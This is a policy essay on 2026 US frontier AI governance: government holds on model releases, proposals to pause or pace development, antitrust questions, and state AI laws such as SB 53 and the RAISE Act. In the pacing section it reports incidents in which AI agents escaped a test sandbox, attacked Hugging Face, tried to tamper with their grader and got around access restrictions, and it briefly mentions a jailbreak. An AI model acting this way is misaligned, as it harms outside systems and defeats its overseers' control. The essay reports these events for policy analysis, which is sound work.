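Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. The order classified the tests, and most senior officials involved were new to the subject. The administration had hired a CAISI director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then dismissed him within days. CAISI's remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball disclosed in the essay that he would soon be joining OpenAI, whose model the government was then holding back, so he had a personal interest in the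 outcome. He had criticized the order before that dispute began.

Ball's economic argument concerns how developers recover their costs. A frontier model earns much of its money in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension uses up 15 percent of it. Developers are also building data centres in the expectation of customers all over the world, and nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved companies. Ball thought investors might panic, which would affect the energy and manufacturing firms that expect to supply the industry.

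Some of his objections were about safety. Developers learn where their safeguards are too loose or too strict by watching many people use a model, which they can't do while it is unavailable. He also feared that restricting the best models to a few users would favour those who already have the most power, including the federal government.

Ball was too pessimistic about how long the restrictions would last. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared both Fable and GPT-5.6 within two weeks. They negotiated the releases privately, however, which fits his complaint about the lack of rules. Londoño (2026) wrote in a mid-July Cato article, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, that nobody yet knew what would make a model safe enough to release.

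Ball's claim that the executive order created the licence is harder to defend. The voluntary framework did not yet exist on 12 June, and the directive relied on export powers that the government would have had without the order. GPT-5.6 is a better example for him, because OpenAI followed a request that, as far as is known, had no legal force. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, because a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable directive.

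### Retaliation against disfavoured firms

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thought that the White House had built "a licensing system in disguise", and that it was worse than an open one. In his view, an official who can block a model without giving public reasons can punish a company for its politics, and the company has no record to dispute and no way to appeal. He considered this power especially dangerous when applied to AI because people use AI to write and publish.

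There were good grounds for suspicion. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a threat to national security after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. The company also supported Democratic candidates and disagreed with the administration about export controls and state laws. Ball, who had worked in the same White House, called Anthropic "a political enemy of this Administration", partly by its own choice. The policy was also hard to reconcile with the administration's other positions. In a post that Zvi reprinted, Ball found it baffling that an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China would bar the British from using American models.

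But the government also held back GPT-5.6, though it had no comparable feud with OpenAI. Trump had said in the spring that Anthropic was "shaping up", and the Commerce Department lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Officials may have used an order against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to cooperate and Anthropic, according to Ball, refused to take Fable down.

Londoño concluded that companies which don't submit to the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable isn't a clean example of that, because Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch. (He also wrote that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe. The company's statement of 12 June mentions joint testing but no assurances.)

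Retaliation is therefore plausible but unproven, though Londoño's case against the procedure doesn't depend on proving it. Without written reasons, neither the company nor the public can tell whether the government acted out of caution or to punish the company, and an honest official can't show that he acted properly.

### The administration's defence

In a fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House said it was working "hand-in-hand" with industry, in contrast to Biden's "top-down" approach. It repeated Wiles's line about winners and losers, and argued that more capable models create security problems that companies and the government have to solve together. Lutnick described the Anthropic negotiations in similar terms. When he restored some access to Mythos 5, he wrote that joint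 work on the risks had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026).

A stronger defence would start from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had said that a model with these abilities was too dangerous for general release. In June officials heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards on its public version, and they could not immediately tell how serious this was. If there was a real chance of attacks on banks or power grids, suspending the model needlessly for a few weeks was a less harmful mistake than wrongly leaving it available.

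That reasoning can justify a short emergency stop, but it doesn't explain the one the government chose. The directive was aimed only at foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. In practice it applied to everyone, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Urgency also doesn't explain why the letter contained so little about the danger Anthropic was supposed to fix.

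The populist right was divided. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed an open letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Blaze (2026) objected to handing such decisions to the security bureaucracy and called the June order an example of "the regulation that will not say its name".

### The safety advocates' reaction

Safety advocates had wanted the government to examine models before release, but few welcomed the way it did so. When Trump withdrew the May draft, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent favoured government tests before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute was campaigning for such rules, and respondents who favoured testing did not necessarily support a secret process. Michael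 Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, correctly predicted that models like Mythos would keep pressure on the administration.

The Fable directive then applied to Anthropic, the developer that many advocates trusted most. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a post on an effective altruist forum, complained that the government had singled out a company known for caution over a narrow jailbreak that also worked on its competitors' models. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

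Tech Policy Press published a different objection, to giving intelligence agencies early access to models. If the NSA studies a model in secret and the developer then releases it, the agency understands what the model can do but the public does not. The article argued that this should not count as a safety review. The June order is open to the same criticism, because it provides for tests and early access but sets no standard models must meet.

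Marc Andreessen blamed the intervention on the people who had warned about AI. Ball rejected this in *What Should Be Done*, arguing that officials were responding to what the models could now do, and that people inside and close to the administration had left it unprepared by mocking the risk. The previous autumn, a leaked draft order had called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". Anthropic's warnings probably did make officials notice the problem sooner. But GPT-5.5 had nearly the same abilities within weeks, so officials would soon have faced the problem even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

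### Intervention without a statute

The tech right had mostly fought AI safety regulation by opposing new laws. The events of 2026 support its warning that officials can abuse a power to approve models, but they also show that blocking a licensing law doesn't stop the government from intervening. Thierer and others had argued that existing law was enough to deal with most harms from AI, but it also allowed the Commerce Department to shut down a model with only a letter. Under the final text of SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court before stopping a release.

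Ball and Londoño both concluded that Congress should write rules that bind the government as well as the companies. Ball would give much of the technical work to private auditors under public supervision. Londoño, writing for a libertarian institute, wants the law to cover only significant risks and to subject officials to oversight.

A new statute alone would not solve the problem. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls and national security labels against AI developers, an administration that disliked the result of the statutory process could still bypass it. Formal procedures can also be political. Londoño accuses the FDA of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons, but a drug company in that position at least has a written decision it can challenge in court.

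## Pausing or pacing AI development

Federal vetting in 2026 delayed the release of finished models, while other proposals would slow their development. The best-known texts proposing this ask for quite different things, though critics often answer them as if they all demanded a stop to AI. These texts are the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and its October 2025 statement on superintelligence; "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of AI companies signed in July 2026; and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

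| Text | Who would stop or slow down | What | For how long | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | All AI laboratories, or governments would make them | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | "Public and verifiable", with no method given |
| 2025 statement | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
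| July 2026 letter | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; perhaps automated AI research later | Not specified | An international effort would develop the tools |
| Amodei's essay | Companies in democratic countries, then others by agreement | The rate at which models improve; training continues | Not fixed, but he hopes to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators working inside each company |

### What the signatories wanted

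More than 31,000 people signed the 2023 letter. AI labs and outside experts were to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules that would make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard, the one required for a criminal conviction, is stricter than anything in SB 1047. But the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research.

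The 2025 statement is one sentence long. Its preamble, reprinted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement doesn't say who would enforce the prohibition or who would decide whether scientists agreed.

The July 2026 letter is the mildest of the four. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counted 1,224 signatures, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later put the number above 1,300. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that the resulting models could exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing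 down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Dario Amodei thinks the pause in AI development proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling a dangerous one. He compares using them for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

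Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors. The other was an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well AI agents could hack. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and tried to tamper with the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

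Amodei's plan starts with evaluators from groups such as METR, which tests AI models, working inside each company with roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Arguments against halting AI therefore do not apply to his plan, although a legal speed limit would still be a serious restraint.

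### Tegmark and Ball on a ban

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended the 2025 statement against Dean Ball in Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball began with the problem of defining superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have largely solved mathematics, will greatly speed up science and will reason about law better than any person. He thinks that such a system could exist without being dangerous, but that a statute against superintelligence might well forbid it. He imagined legislators allowing GPT-6 and banning GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening.

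Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could name the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon or overthrowing the government, and require a company to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause them. He said the statement was deliberately vague, to build public agreement first and let experts write the law afterwards.

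Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, not a ban, so the usual objections to licensing apply. Ball said that aviation regulators check that parts meet technical standards rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that the plane won't crash, and that nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark cited nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. But engineers base such calculations on long experience with pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable record, as Carpenter and Ezell observed in comparing AI regulation with drug approval.

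(Tegmark's main example of why regulators should demand evidence was thalidomide, which he said had maimed over 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the FDA never approved the drug for morning sickness. The correct history suits his argument better.)

Ball and Tegmark came closest to agreeing when they discussed a very narrow rule. Ball said he wouldn't worry about the results if the Supreme Court voted on every frontier model and considered only whether it was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. He worried, as with SB 1047, that people whose jobs AI threatened would gain a say in a broader decision. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the government. Neither explored how a legislature could keep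 the rule that narrow.

Ball objected to the ban itself because it would concentrate power. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. That group would have a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". His worst fear is tyranny, ahead of losing to China. He described a society in which a few people control AI, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little say over their lives.

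Tegmark didn't answer the point about the exempt group. He also worried about concentrated power, but expected it to come from the race itself, which would leave everyone dependent on handouts from a government or a technology company. Both dangers are plausible. But only a worldwide prohibition needs an authority able to stop every developer on earth. The July letter and Amodei's essay propose cooperation between governments that keep their own powers, so Ball's objection applies much less to them.

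Tegmark was more persuasive on learning from mistakes. Societies let people drive cars and added seat belts later, but they don't sell hydrogen bombs and work out the safeguards later. Ball doesn't think lawsuits can deal with the largest disasters. He preferred safeguards at physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. That would help against an engineered pathogen, but not against an AI system that escaped human control.

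Delaying AI can also do harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Tegmark would continue developing "controllable tools", such as self-driving cars and the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and would hold back only superintelligence, for 20 years if necessary. This approach works if the tools can deliver most of AI's benefits, but Ball expects many of those benefits to come from the very general systems that a ban might cover.

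The two men also disagreed about the size of the danger. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if nobody regulates AI. If losing control would kill all 8 billion people in the world, a ban that worked perfectly would save an average of 800,000 lives on Ball's estimate and more than 7.2 billion on Tegmark's. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so if AI could have prevented even 2 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to more deaths than the ban would prevent on Ball's estimate, but no likely delay would do so on Tegmark's.

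### Losing the lead to China

According to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". JD Vance had explained the worry about losing the race more fully in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

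This is a good argument against a halt in America alone, but none of the four texts proposes one. The 2023 letter called for the pause to include "all key actors", though the government moratorium it proposed as a fallback could easily have bound only the countries that passed it.

The July 2026 letter called for tools that would let countries slow down together, by inspecting their rivals rather than trusting them. It didn't ask America to give anything up, so "unilateral disarmament", a common label for any proposed slowdown, describes it particularly badly. Zvi read the letter as a request to prepare for future coordination without changing the pace now.

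The China objection is stronger against the second step of Amodei's plan, because American companies could slow down before China had agreed to anything. If Chinese developers kept their pace, each month of delay would shorten the American lead by a month. Gaining "an extra year or two" would therefore require a lead at least that long, but DeepSeek's R1 appeared only about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

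Amodei thinks America's lead over China is large enough for reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter export controls to slow China down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that the lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier far by themselves. If they rely on copying American models, a slowdown in America would slow them too. The plan is reasonable if either man is right, but a government that doubted both would have grounds to reject it.

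In the debate, Tegmark instead distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with controllable tools, from a "suicide race" to build superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to stay out of the second race because it would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence, he said that Elon Musk had told him about warning Chinese officials of this in 2023, and that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand and doesn't show that the warning caused the regulations. The Party wants control, but it could misjudge a system's danger as easily as an American company could.

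Alberto reports that China called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run Global Times accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese therefore feared that a slowdown would lock in America's lead, the opposite of Trump's fear that America would lose it. The two governments still set up a hotline for AI incidents that September. IFP recommends using their official dialogue on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which is close to what the employees had asked for.

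### Checking that anyone has slowed down

A country can't rely on an agreement if it can't detect cheating. The signatories of the July letter conceded this objection in advance, saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Fortune.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country build AI above a specified level of capability. Inspectors could look for very large training runs, but capability is harder to observe because the compute needed to reach a given level falls over time. Fixed compute thresholds go out of date for the same reason. A company could also let AI systems do its research without building anything an inspector would notice from outside.

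Evaluators inside the company would notice more. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September and OpenAI followed, but Zvi complained in November that neither was providing the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that size would give Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. Even fully independent evaluators inside American companies couldn't report on what Chinese laboratories are doing.

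### An agreement among competitors

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight warn that under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, a court could view a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) says Amodei asked for a waiver that would let the leading laboratories discuss joint limits.

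Critics on the right and left objected. The American Conservative called the result a cartel that would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company currently in the lead.

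*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal by safety researchers, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause similar work while they investigate the danger. The paper identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle to the scheme. Anthropic later asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

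Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. That would help companies share test results or methods of defence. An agreement to build better models more slowly is legally riskier, and Holland & Knight say that existing protections for joint research would only partly cover it.

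Whether pacing would work like a cartel depends on its terms. An ordinary cartel raises prices by restricting output and keeping out new competitors. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would instead hold back leaders such as Anthropic and give other companies time to catch up. But the critics would be right if the limit imposed heavy compliance costs on small companies, or if the leaders wrote it among themselves.

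A law could avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with it aren't conspiring. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, and says that some forms of coordination will need government support. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, and the president opposes a slowdown. The July letter has no enforcement mechanism. Zvi, who is sympathetic, worries that Amodei's proposed risk reports and audits lack "teeth", because a company could satisfy the rules on paper without becoming any safer.

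### Voluntary restraint

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem companies face without a law. Each might be better off if all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

Anthropic's history is evidence of this pressure. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if he believes that restraint works only when rivals share it, but the policy change also shows that a voluntary pledge offers little assurance once keeping it would hurt the company.

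Companies did pause some work that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It postponed its largest planned run until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, six days later. In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic had discovered that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

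These pauses show that a company will interrupt profitable work when its own systems misbehave. But they were all partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume. They provide little evidence about whether a company would slow its entire programme to avoid a danger that hadn't yet appeared, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests that it wouldn't do so alone.

Lawfare quotes one market-leading developer as saying that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even then, because it would gain more by racing than by stopping. If the developer means what it says, reliable verification might be nearly enough to produce a slowdown; otherwise, only a law with penalties would work. The statement remains untested because nobody can yet prove to the company that its competitors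 have slowed down or paused.

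## State AI bills and the attempts to override them

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but state legislatures have passed many AI laws. In 2025 state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CFO Dive notes that this trade group lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Critics of AI regulation cite totals like these as evidence of a flood of bills, and Sacks has blamed Anthropic for it. But very few of the bills concern the catastrophes that worry safety advocates.

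### What the count contains

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for its clients, reached nearly the same total. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports 1,136 bills and 136 laws by late November, up from 635 bills and 99 laws in 2024. The firm counts a bill as "AI-related" if it sets up a committee to study AI, subsidises AI investment or deals with self-driving cars or facial recognition. It even counts "right to compute" bills, which limit what governments may regulate. In some states, legislators introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and MultiState counts each copy.

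Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, of which about 20 passed. It left out hundreds of others that mentioned AI in passing, updated criminal codes, paid for training or created task forces. Brookings' *How Different States Are Approaching AI* (2025) found 260 measures, of which 22 had passed by late June.

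*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) cites a tracker run by a privacy professionals' association, which listed 56 state AI bills and 6 laws in July. The tracker covers only general rules for private organisations. The paper was written for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposes preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), but it also quotes Dean Ball, then a Trump official, as saying that only a few dozen of the thousand bills were substantive regulation.

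Sorting MultiState's 136 laws by subject gives this:

| Subject | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Making or sharing deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 65 |
| Government's own use of AI | 19 |
| Study groups, tests of self-driving cars and other laws that impose no duties | 26 |
| Duties for private firms in health care | 9 |
| Duties for chatbot operators, mostly to protect children or people at risk of harming themselves | 5 |
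| Other duties for private firms, such as rules on pricing software | 11 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 |

The law on catastrophic risk is California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act became the second such law in December, after MultiState had published its list. CCIA's figure of 131 includes neither because it uses data from 10 July. No state passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems that year, although Texas banned using AI to discriminate intentionally.

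The bills that failed also had little to do with catastrophe. For the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), students sorted the introduced bills by theme. Government use came first, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113, labelling and transparency with 91, and child safety with 72. Their data are preliminary, and their categories differ from MultiState's. They found 64 introduced bills on biometrics and deepfakes, while MultiState counts 65 deepfake laws that passed.

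No tracker records who sponsored every bill, so any figure for the safety movement's share is an estimate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as that bill's sponsors. Similar frontier bills appeared in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Allowing for duplicates in two chambers and a few bills elsewhere, ten is a reasonable guess for the movement's bills that year, or 0.9 percent of MultiState's total. Safety groups may also have backed bills on other subjects, but 40 more would still leave their share under 5 percent.

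Legislators in both parties wrote most of the state AI bills in response to fake pornography, chatbots that talked to children about suicide, and their own governments' use of AI, so safety advocates did not cause the surge in bills. Winters and Weiland found that 62 percent of the AI bills signed in 2025 came from states that Trump had won. But the safety movement's few bills matter disproportionately to companies like Anthropic and Google because they regulate frontier developers directly, while a deepfake law usually punishes the person who made the fake.

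### Colorado's law on discrimination

The best example of a burdensome state law is Colorado's SB 205, enacted in May 2024, which targeted algorithmic discrimination rather than AI safety. It required AI developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from such discrimination, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025) explains. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so the law could apply to a bank or landlord that had never built a model. IAPP's *US State AI Legislation* calls it the first major commercial AI law to apply across sectors.

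Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the state's AI bill with misgivings that dozens of local start-ups and small businesses shared. He later asked Congress to preempt state laws like this one. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* quotes Polis's warning that the act would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI".

In 2025 the act's original sponsor proposed to cut back the duties on businesses that use AI, but legislators couldn't agree on a compromise. In August they postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving notice. EPIC, the Electronic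 Privacy Information Center, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The original act therefore never took effect, so forecasts of its cost can't be checked against events. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. The critics were probably right that the act was too broad and too vague, since the governor who signed it agreed with much of their criticism. But we can learn little from the act about AI safety regulation, because it had nothing to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control. Bills modelled on it also fared badly in other states. In 2025 Virginia's came closest to becoming law, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

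### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 followed a report that Newsom had requested when he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, but took no position on any bill.

The law concerns much larger harms than Colorado's. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. The definition excludes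 risk from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million of revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use.

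Under SB 53, a company largely decides what rules go in its framework, and the state can punish it for breaking them or for misleading the public about them. This makes the law easy to comply with, but it also means a company can lower its risk of punishment by promising little. A legislative committee had wanted annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

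New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The remaining differences from California's law include a shorter reporting deadline and an office with power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

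| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million of revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| State office | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules |
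| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Fines under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is, according to the California Legislature's analysis. For the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

CCIA opposed both bills. Its *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025) objects that SB 53 "inappropriately focuses on large developers" when small companies can also build dangerous models. That is a reasonable point about safety, and Newsom had made a similar one in vetoing SB 1047. But CCIA also complains that state AI laws are especially hard on small businesses, and a legislature can't meet both objections with the same threshold.

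### The patchwork argument

Joshua Levine, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the most developed economic case against state AI laws. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the Cato Institute, Levine (2025) argues that when a state regulates AI, people first lose the money companies spend on compliance and what that money would otherwise have produced. Later they lose the products that nobody builds, such as a drug that would have existed under a lighter law.

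Levine thinks these losses are unusually large for AI because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can improve work in almost every industry. A rule requiring approval whenever someone adapts a model to a new task would slow a manufacturer as well as a chatbot company. He also doubts that state governments have the technical staff to enforce such rules well. Like McCune and Midha, he expects large companies to cope with the rules better than new ones.

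A state's AI law also imposes costs on people in other states. Levine writes of a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products for California because its market is so large, and everyone else gets the product that California's legislators wanted. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that laboratories cannot afford 50 training runs, each of which may last for months. If one state makes a developer change how it trains a model, people in the other 49 use the changed model too, but they can't vote against the legislators who required the change.

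In answer to the idea of states as "laboratories of democracy", a phrase from an opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* argues that state experiments work best when their effects stay inside the state. For the same reason, a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* advises states to police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. The firm says broader laws hurt start-ups and open-source developers most, since they can't easily keep their products out of one state.

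These arguments describe two different problems. If every company follows California's rules everywhere, the country has one set of rules, and the complaint is that Californians chose it. Companies face a patchwork only when state rules conflict or use different definitions. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave an example of conflicting rules at a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws require services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the collection or storage of personal information they might use for verification.

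SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't conflict in this way. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March that must be reported in both states but puts nobody in imminent danger, its report is due by 4 March in New York and by 16 March in California. Filing both reports by 4 March meets both deadlines. Neither law requires a company to train a different model for each state. SB 53 also lets California accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own. The two laws have become more alike so far, but they could still diverge as New York's new office writes rules, which is a reason to prefer a national law eventually.

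Colorado's original act fits the patchwork argument much better. It applied to a huge number of ordinary businesses, and complying with 20 different state definitions of algorithmic discrimination would have been expensive for a company that hires nationally. Levine overstates his case when he says the act prohibited innovations not shown to be safe beforehand, since a duty of reasonable care doesn't require such proof. But he is right that a broad, vague duty can discourage useful products.

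Levine's evidence about the size of the loss is weaker. He notes that America's seven largest technology companies are together worth 20 times as much as Europe's, and that American start-ups received 165 percent more venture capital in 2023. He considers European regulation a main cause. But America's lead in technology is much older than the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, and Europe also has smaller capital markets and many languages. Comparing two continents cannot isolate the effect of regulation, let alone the effect of a law that makes a few American companies publish safety plans.

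The spillover argument also applies to the benefits of state laws. If a California law prevents a cyberattack on the national power grid, people in Ohio benefit without paying for it. State legislators who think only of their own voters may therefore regulate too little against a national catastrophe as easily as too much. Either way, the argument supports action by Congress, but not a federal law that blocks state laws without replacing them.

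### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, enough to send every adult citizen $2,500.

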